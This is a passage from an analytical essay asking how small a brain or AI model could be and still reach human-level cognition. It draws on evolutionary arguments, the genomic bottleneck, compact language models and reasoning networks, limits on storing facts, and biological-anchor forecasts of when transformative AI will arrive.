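Evolution may not have produced a more efficient brain, even if one is possible, because small animals gain too little from intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that learning benefits an animal less the sooner it is likely to die, and most small mammals die young. Greater intelligence can also use more energy and delay maturity. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as defences against parasites. A rat-sized brain might therefore be capable of human-level intelligence, even though rats never faced selection pressure to evolve one.

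Evolution can also get stuck with a worse design because it works in small steps. In the eyes of vertebrates (animals with backbones), nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensing cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind, and have no blind spot. No vertebrate has evolved this better layout, probably because animals with a halfway version would see worse.

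Selection has also left our brains less compact than they could be. No large mammalian brain packs neurons as densely as a parrot's does, and that density would at least halve the volume of ours.

All these brains are made of neurons, which have to grow from an embryo and take in nutrients. Their fastest signals travel at around 100 metres a second, millions of times slower than signals in a metal wire. Evolution's failure to produce a 1.4-gram brain with human intelligence is therefore some evidence about the limits of brains made of cells, but very little evidence about minds made of anything else.

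Selection has also had little time to adapt the brain to science and mathematics. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) notes that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and quotes Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". A hundred thousand years is about 4,000 human generations, only twice as long as a mutation with a 1% advantage takes to spread. Many mutations can spread at once, but there has been little time for improvements that build on one another.

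Bostrom has argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization. If intelligence rises gradually, the first species able to start one will be only just intelligent enough to do so. Its technology then changes much faster than its genes, and it takes over the niche before a more intelligent species can evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that all the other hominids have gone extinct.

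This is a good reason to think that smarter brains than ours are possible. It is a weaker reason to think that smaller brains could match ours, because a species can be barely clever enough for science and still have very efficient neurons. The circuits we use for seeing and moving are old, and selection has had plenty of time to make them efficient. If our brains are wasteful, it is more likely to be in how we do newer things like physics.

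### Building a brain from a gigabyte

Selection can preserve improvements to the brain's wiring only through the genome, an animal's full set of DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador compares this with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. To identify one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the whole list would take:

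10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that some animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that its genome could list every connection with room to spare. The table also includes the alien, assuming it has 86 million neurons, 0.1 to 0.9 trillion synapses and a genome the size of ours.

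| | Bits to list the wiring | Bits in the genome | Wiring ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | at most 90,000 | 200 million | less than 0.001 |
| The alien | 2.6 to 24 trillion | 6 billion | 440 to 4,000 |
| Human | 3,700 trillion | 6 billion | about 600,000 |

Our genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", would wire a grid of any size. The cortex also seems to repeat similar modules many times, which further reduces the number of instructions needed. Learning then adjusts the connections.

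Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability could survive such a bottleneck. They trained an artificial network with about 636,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as its genome. It took the labels of any two units in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used these outputs to rebuild the large network, trained it a little more, then updated the small network to match. They repeated this 500 times.

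A "genome" 322 times smaller than the network it described could produce a network that identified 94% of digits correctly before any further training. An ordinary network scored about 98% after full training, and guessing would score 10%. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the score was 79%. In a simple video game, performance held up even with a genome about 3,500 times smaller.

The compressed networks performed better at first but learned no faster afterwards. But compression did sometimes improve what they learned. Simulated cheetahs trained in the usual way often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those that started from compressed instructions ran normally. The latter also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

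People who think the brain is close to optimal can cite the genomic bottleneck as a source of its refinement. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador argues that these abilities come from hundreds of millions of years of selection acting on quadrillions of animals, and that the small genome may have kept only the most general wiring rules. If he is right, a child's fast learning depends on the results of that long selection, which engineers would have to replace somehow.

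The bottleneck can also support the opposite view, that engineers need only write a fairly short program and let it learn, without repeating evolution. A contributor to the online discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* estimates that evolution contributed less than 100 megabytes to the mind, because much of our DNA has nothing to do with the brain. People learn perhaps a few gigabytes in a lifetime. Another contributor objects that evolution used far more computation than a single brain does. The objection has some force, because even a short program can be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 800 million possible programs that are 100 megabytes long.

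A brain grown from short rules is also unlikely to have every connection in the best place. Learning can correct some of this, but a designer who could place each connection separately might need fewer neurons. This is a reason to expect waste in large brains, though nobody has measured how much.

The alien's wiring would be easier to encode in a genome than ours. The full wiring list would be 440 to 4,000 times too long for its genome, which is close to the range of compression that Shuvaev and colleagues achieved. The comparison is loose, because their networks recognised digits, which is nothing like doing science. But a small brain could inherit a much larger share of its wiring than a large one, which would help if it had too little spare capacity to learn everything from experience.

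### Did birds and mammals evolve intelligence separately?

If complex cognition evolved more than once, we can compare the brains that evolution produced each time. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Both groups now process what they sense with a similar three-stage circuit in the pallium. One group of neurons receives the signals, another combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

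Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over where these circuits came from. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their shared ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the bird and mammal circuits grow from different parts of the pallium, so he thought they had evolved separately.

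Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question with newer methods. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos at different ages and compared the results with mice and geckos. In one of the chick's main circuits, the neurons that receive signals form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before the receiving ones, and the neurons that combine signals form last. The circuits also start in different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways in the embryo.

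The separation is incomplete. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues made an atlas of cell types for *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal regions have diverged. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that control genes and found that some excitatory neurons in birds still resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles had been closer to the truth. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a related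 debate, over which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, as unresolved.

Even partly independent evolution makes it less likely that complex cognition required a single lucky accident. What it implies about efficiency is less clear. Two lineages may have evolved similar circuits because few designs work well. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent vertebrate brain. But birds and mammals started with many of the same cell types and genes, so both may have settled on the best design available from that starting point, even if better ones exist. Octopuses are a more independent case. Their brains are very different from ours, and they can solve puzzles and unscrew jars.

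### Every observer comes from a lucky planet

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence may not show that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Because this observation is equally likely either way, by Bayes' rule it seems to leave the odds of the two possibilities unchanged.

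Philosophers disagree about this step. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand wake up in numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to get a low number if there were ten people and had a 1% chance if there were a thousand, so you should favour ten by 100 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to possibilities that contain more people, so you favour a thousand by 100 to 1 before you see your room number. The low number then brings the odds back to even.

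If we accept the second assumption, our existence strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to learning so much about biology from almost no evidence. Without the second assumption, we have to judge how easily intelligence evolves from facts about Earth that observers were not guaranteed to find.

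The intelligence of crows and octopuses is a fact of this kind, since humans could have evolved without it. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Evolving tool use from a primitive nervous system therefore can't be extraordinarily hard, unless that ancestor already had some rare feature that both lineages needed. It is less certain how hard it is to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence, because that has happened only once. But if the first technological species prevents others from evolving, most such species would be alone even if the step were easy.

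Timing provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n unlikely steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's, so:

- seven steps: 0.8⁷ ≈ 21%
- a hundred steps: 0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ one in five billion

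So there were probably only a handful of these steps. In the model, the steps also fall fairly evenly over time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The evolution of human intelligence from an ape's therefore probably didn't require a long series of unlikely events.

Observers must have brains good enough for observing, but this selection effect doesn't require those brains to weigh 1.4 kilograms, as ours do. If two-gram brains with human intelligence were easy to evolve, many observers would probably have them. Our large brains are therefore evidence that such brains are hard to evolve, but only slight evidence, because we are a single species.

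### Bird muscle and the Wright brothers' engine

Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that engineers don't need to match evolution's efficiency. In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have listed many things that nobody understood about birds, such as how buzzards soar without flapping. Kokotajlo argues that these mysteries had little effect on when powered flight arrived. His research assistant collected figures for historical engines, which show that their power-to-weight ratio improved over time. Aeroplanes appeared at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle in this respect.

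On this account, the Wright brothers' insight and experiments determined who flew first, but not in which decade. With engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, even a crude design could have flown. Kokotajlo suggests that the size of an artificial network and the length of its training may matter for AI as engine power did for flight. A simple network ten times the size of a human brain might be enough.

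The comparison shows that engineers can sometimes use brute force in place of a refined design. A sceptic who points to a clever feature of the brain therefore has to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon work out how to provide it. But Kokotajlo's argument doesn't make the alien more plausible, because it relies on selection having made brains economical. The more economical they already are, the less room there is for a brain a thousand times smaller.

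Zador argued in 2019 that the comparison fails because what people call general intelligence is a narrow set of human abilities. A plane flies faster than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish, and he argued that only a machine built on the brain's principles could do what we do. His conclusion looks too strong, because AI systems are now near or above human level at many skills without copying the brain closely.

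Flight may also be an unusually easy case. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while human-level cognition has evolved once. Many ingredients of human cognition, such as memory and tool use, are more widespread, but species may have inherited some of them from shared ancestors rather than evolving them separately. Flight is also only one invention, chosen by someone who already knew the outcome. Kokotajlo himself calls the comparison weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

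He also sketched a better argument for the sceptics. Running a company or designing chips might require learning from as little experience as people do, and larger networks might not improve quickly enough to manage that. He was not persuaded, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need to be as energy-efficient as birds, which proved false.

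## What have AI systems shown about how small a capable mind can be?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (2018) that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than any person. People play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as handling objects and judging what others will do. A simple program designed for chess beats them using a tiny fraction of the computation.

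Christiano suspected that science is partly like chess, in that evolution never selected our ancestors for doing it, though science makes better use of a human brain. He thought it conceivable that a mind only as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do them much better than people. He considered it a safe guess that a brain a tenth the size of ours could still speed up technological progress dramatically. He also found a hundredth plausible, or a thousandth, which is the size of the alien's brain.

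In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A honeybee has about 1 billion synapses, at least 20 times the number of parameters in that network.

Christiano's claim is less secure if we compare computation instead of size. A network of this type uses most of its parameters once for each of the board's 64 squares, so judging one position could take about 3 billion multiplications and as many additions. Carlsmith's synapse-counting method puts a honeybee's brain at between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ FLOP/s, enough to judge at most about 15 positions a second. Programs like AlphaZero normally examine thousands a second, but they beat people so easily that they could probably search less and still win.

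Byrnes also doubts that a better design would greatly reduce the computation needed for general intelligence. When people propose a new structure for general intelligence, he usually concludes that the brain already works that way or does something better. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### The same scores with fewer parameters

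Language models provide a broader test than chess, because developers build them in many sizes and give them the same exams. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability models get from each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how large a model built the same way would have to be to reach any given score. They call this the effective size:

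density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with three times as many parameters would. Among 29 open models, which anyone can download, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B matched or beat Mistral-7B with about 35% of the parameters, and it was released four months later, in February 2024.

At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score would fall a thousandfold in less than three years. Actual models seem to have shrunk more slowly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in two to three years, while the law predicts at least a hundredfold. The comparison is rough because the law describes the densest model at each date, and the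 70-billion-parameter model may not have been one. Xiao and colleagues also warn that the rate depends on which exams they use. Estimates of progress in training, which count computation instead of parameters, are slower too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply the computation needed halves every six to eight months.

One way to make a good small model is distillation, which means training it on a larger model's output. The larger model produces worked solutions, or its probabilities for each next word, and the smaller one learns to reproduce them. This gives the smaller model much more guidance than it would get from learning only whether its final answer was right. But distillation works only if a larger model has learned first. Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning (deleting the less useful parts of a network) usually lowered a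 model's density, the ratio of its effective size to its actual size.

### One graphics card in December 2026

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. Its design, called a mixture of experts, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 17.5 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090, one such card, has 24 gigabytes of memory.

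According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), the model scored 25 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table compares this score with those of other models.

| | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | unpublished | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | not given | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 20 |

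The new model beats one with more than three times as many parameters and comes close to Luna, a recent OpenAI model, though OpenAI has stronger ones. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, found that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

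*GVS5H*, a 2026 software project by slee-persis, reports that five Qwen3.8-27B models can run on a single card and together match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a narrower task, hard problems from a coding test. Li roughly estimates that Fable 5 has between 1.1 and 11.2 trillion parameters. If that is right, each Qwen model, with 27 billion, is at least 40 times smaller.

However, a model that runs on one graphics card isn't always small. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes a 748-billion-parameter model that wrote about 79 tokens a second on a machine with one such card. The model's files take up 510 gigabytes, and most had to sit in the machine's ordinary memory.

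### Seven million parameters and a grid puzzle

Some networks much smaller than large language models do well on puzzles that seem to need reasoning. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. On both, it outscored several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

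The network makes up for its size by working on the same answer repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer, and a set of numbers that it uses as working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times.

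An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3% on the first version, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Replacing the two networks with a single smaller one improved the score. Vasas and Chittka's simulated bee saved neurons in a similar way, by inspecting shapes one after another instead of all at once.

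The Tiny Recursive Model cannot explain its rule, write a letter or solve an ordinary maths problem. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that researchers train such networks from scratch on the competition's own tasks. The model also learns "task embeddings", extra sets of numbers for individual puzzles, which are not included in the figure of 7 million. It has to train on an unfamiliar ARC puzzle's examples before attempting the puzzle, whereas a person can start thinking about it right away.

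The training also relies on what *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) calls heavy data augmentation, which means making many altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating the grid or swapping its colours. Researchers choose changes that they already know will leave the puzzle's rule intact. Some of the understanding therefore comes from people, much as *Portia*'s hunting skills came from evolution. The model shows that a very small network can learn complicated rules for one kind of problem, but it gives little reason to think that a network of that size could learn a new kind without help.

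### Facts don't shrink

Reasoning may become more compact as methods improve, but an arbitrary fact can't be worked out from other facts, so it has to be stored. If a university could have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Studies that Li cites found that language models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of such knowledge per parameter, so one founding year would fill the capacity of about three to five parameters.

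Li tested this limit with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At a fixed size, scores rose by less than 2 points a year, too little to distinguish from zero. They would have risen by about 15 points a year if factual knowledge had followed the densing law.

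Two researchers reran Li's analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, mostly the harder ones, and found that the scoring software didn't work as Li's paper described. They corrected both problems and repeated the analysis in several other ways, but still found no improvement over time.

Thinking for longer doesn't supply missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but gave no benefit on the most obscure questions.

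We can combine the storage figures with the estimates of how much a person knows:

| Estimate of what a person knows | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 1 billion | 0.3 to 0.5 billion |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 80 billion | 22 to 40 billion |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 800 billion | 220 to 400 billion |

By the first two estimates, Qwen4-35B-A3B can store about as much as a person knows. Its design also separates storage from computation. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses for each token. Qwen's page for the model lists 57 billion parameters, not 35 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* attributes most of the difference to about 20 billion parameters of "n-gram embeddings", which work like a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Alibaba evidently found it worthwhile to add a large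 store that takes very little computation to use.

A small model could also look facts up, as human scientists do, so it would need to store much less. But nobody can look up a connection between two ideas without first suspecting that it exists.

Broad ability also seems hard to fit into a small model, though nobody has measured this as neatly. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model from the previous generation, on only 6 of 12 tests. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using earlier small Qwen models in a software business. The graphics card that ran them paid for itself within three months. But the models made things up and got stuck in endless loops, especially when Ellis compressed them to fit a consumer card, so he couldn't leave them unsupervised. He was replying to people who called them nearly as good as Opus, then one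 of Anthropic's best models, presumably because they had judged by shorter or easier tasks.

### A brain beside a model

The next table compares Qwen4-35B-A3B with a human brain. The training entries assume 30 trillion tokens, which is typical of recent models, and about three-quarters of a word per token. They also assume that the data centre performed 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which is realistic for modern AI chips.

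| | Human brain | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses or parameters | about 100 trillion in the cortex | 35 to 57 billion |
| Running compute | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second |
| Power while running | 20 W | up to 450 W on an RTX 4090 |
| Training compute | about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years | perhaps 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Training energy | 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years | perhaps 300 megawatt-hours |
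| Words of language | about 200 million | perhaps 20 trillion |

The model's running compute comes from multiplying its 3 billion active parameters by two operations per token. Its training compute follows a common rule that Xiao and colleagues also use:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

The human word count assumes that someone hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 30 years.

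A model that runs on one graphics card has about one parameter for every 2,000 synapses in the human cortex, and uses less than a thousandth of the computation usually attributed to the brain. On these two measures it is as efficient as the alien, so if it had human-level cognition, the alien's advantage would be real. But it lacks the alien's breadth and reliability. Parameters and synapses also aren't equivalent, because a computer can reuse one parameter in many calculations.

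The largest models with published sizes are closer in size to a crow's brain. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship, has 2.4 trillion parameters. The highest neuron count for a songbird is 2.17 billion, and that bird would have about 2.2 trillion synapses if it had 1,000 per neuron, as honeybees do. Nobody has confirmed that ratio for crows, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Christiano's crow-sized scientist is about as big as existing models.

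The model uses more power than a brain, but it generates text much faster than a person talks. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. The card would use up to 6 joules per token at the 79 tokens a second that Axel Labs recorded, not counting the rest of the machine. Someone speaking 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so a 20-watt brain also uses about 6 joules per token.

The clearest human advantage is in learning, since the model trains on about 100,000 times as many words as a person ever encounters. The word count understates human experience, because people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they start with a brain that evolution has prepared. Even so, present AI methods seem to need far more experience than a person, though far fewer parts than a brain. Of the alien's possible advantages, they come closest to having fewer neurons and are furthest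 from needing less experience.

### How big are the best models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li tried to estimate them using his test of how many obscure facts a model can recall. He compared scores across open models, whose sizes are known, to see how recall varies with size. A closed model's score should then indicate its size.

An early version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The corrections in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, and the two researchers took this drop as a sign that the method is unreliable. Li replied that he had produced the paper in about four days, mostly with AI agents, and agreed that "no single point estimate is honest". He now estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters.

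Frequent refusals to answer also make a model look smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals in the newer versions rather than to a smaller model. The strongest models could therefore have from tens to several hundred times as many parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B.

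Size is only one of the things that buy a high score. The total computation behind an answer is:

operations per token × tokens written × number of copies

Five copies of a model that each write 100,000 tokens do 500 times as much computation as one copy that writes 1,000. Qwen4-35B-A3B got its score of 25 at its highest reasoning setting, which lets it think longest, and slee-persis needed five models to match Fable 5. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" models may work similarly. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4% on Li's factual questions and ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so Pro's advantage probably comes from more work on each problem rather than more stored knowledge.

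The best results therefore don't show how small a capable mind can be. A team of large models working for days may succeed where a single small model fails, but its success doesn't show whether it needed large models, long runs or many copies. Fewer, better-designed models might have done the same job.

### Necessary size or wasteful methods?

People who think size is necessary can point out that the best models at any given time tend to be large. Small models match their test scores months later, often after training on a larger model's output, and then turn out to be less reliable outside those tests. Because small models are much cheaper to run, companies would have a strong reason to build them first if it were easy to give them the same abilities.

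The other interpretation is that models are large because current methods are wasteful. Whenever a small model matches the previous year's best model on a test, the older model was bigger than that test required. Large models also store a huge number of facts that no single person knows and that a human-level mind would not need. And if a child can learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a large model, there must be better ways of learning than the ones developers use now.

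The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for reasoning. When a large model passes a test, it shows that its size is enough. Only the failure of smaller models could suggest that this size is necessary, and so far later small models have often passed where earlier ones failed. The size required may still stop falling before it reaches the alien's. Recent small models have been catching up on exams with clear answers, but the alien would also have to choose its own questions and work on them for years without getting stuck in a loop.

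Storing facts requires some minimum capacity. But if each of the alien's synapses can store as much as a model parameter, its brain might hold everything a person knows, even by Byrnes's higher estimate, with some space left over. Nobody knows whether that space would be enough for the rest of human-level cognition.

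## Would the possibility of efficient minds bring human-level AI closer?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how much computation the training would take. A small-brained alien would be a second example, and an estimate based on it would be much lower.

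### Six ways to get a number from a brain

Cotra started with the compute needed to run a brain, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To turn this into training compute, she had to decide how much training a brain receives. There are several reasonable answers, and Epoch AI's guide to her report describes the six she used.

| Anchor | What training would involve | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
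| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as our genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

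The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

A "horizon" is how much a model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. People can tell immediately if the model predicts the next word, but they might have to wait years if it runs a company. Each training example takes more computation when the horizon is longer. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

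For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, like a nematode worm, and that this went on for 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the worms lived in, which could be small or enormous.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, down to a limit that depended on the anchor. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

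In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had decided that automating AI research would be transformative enough. In January 2026 she published predictions for the coming year, and a month later she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

### Does the brain tell us anything about a different design?

Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that comparing how much they use is pointless. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to base a prediction on the number of operations a brain performs.

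Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the computation required falls as people learn more about building minds, but that nobody can plot how fast.

Yudkowsky believed that minds could be much more efficient than the human brain, but he did not think anyone could use that to calculate a date for human-level AI. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, quotes him as saying that the brain's software is not even 1% as efficient as it could be.

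Karnofsky replied that Cotra's model gives a rough upper bound. Once developers can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably do so or find a cheaper way first. If there are cheaper designs no one has found yet, her dates would be too late. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

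The upper bound holds only if the brute-force method would succeed. Yudkowsky expected networks like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large they became. That looks wrong now, since developers have improved well beyond GPT-3 using methods descended from it. But his expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median.

Karnofsky also said he would not bet on AI software becoming more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's in the coming decades, whatever might be possible in principle. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that the alien is possible but disagree about the forecast.

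Biology might also supply a lower bound. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* suggests that training will take at least as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, if our learning methods are less efficient than human learning. With Cotra's figures, this lower bound is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the upper bound from evolution is 10⁴¹. An alien with a thousandth of our neurons and a childhood as long as ours would need only 10²¹ FLOP, so engineers who copied it could train an AI with much less computation than the lower bound.

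### Cannell's model has no room for the alien

Cannell used biology to argue for much earlier dates than Cotra's. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of the best brains and AI systems depends mainly on their total training compute:

ability ∝ operations per second × time spent learning

He compared eight brains or parts of brains with nine artificial networks. These are some of his estimates:

| | Training compute (operations) |
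|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The reasoning is that evolution selects against brains that waste energy and competition selects against companies that waste computation, so the best systems of each kind should get similar value from their training. Cannell extrapolated the growth of AI training runs and predicted that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of this happening by 2032.

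The alien, with a thousandth of our computing power and a childhood as long as ours, would have a training compute of 10²², between a cat's and a raven's. If it thought as well as a human, Cannell's model would be badly wrong. So anyone who uses his model to forecast early AI can't also use the alien to argue that AI will come even earlier.

The model ranks the animals correctly, but that is a modest success because animals with bigger brains tend to live longer. Most of the networks did a single job, such as playing Go or transcribing speech, so Cannell had to judge for himself how they compared with animals. He also had to explain why pilot whales, which have 37 billion cortical neurons by the older count, aren't smarter than people, and he suggested that they mature sooner and have less opportunity to use tools. This explanation is unnecessary if the true count is nearer 3 billion.

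### How many years is a factor of a thousand worth?

Suppose we learned that human-level AI needs a thousand times less computation than we had thought, and developers could take advantage of this immediately. How much sooner it would arrive depends on how fast "effective compute" is growing. Effective compute is the computation developers can afford, multiplied by how much more their algorithms get out of it than before. If the requirement falls by a factor F and effective compute grows g-fold a year, then:

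years saved = ln F ÷ ln g

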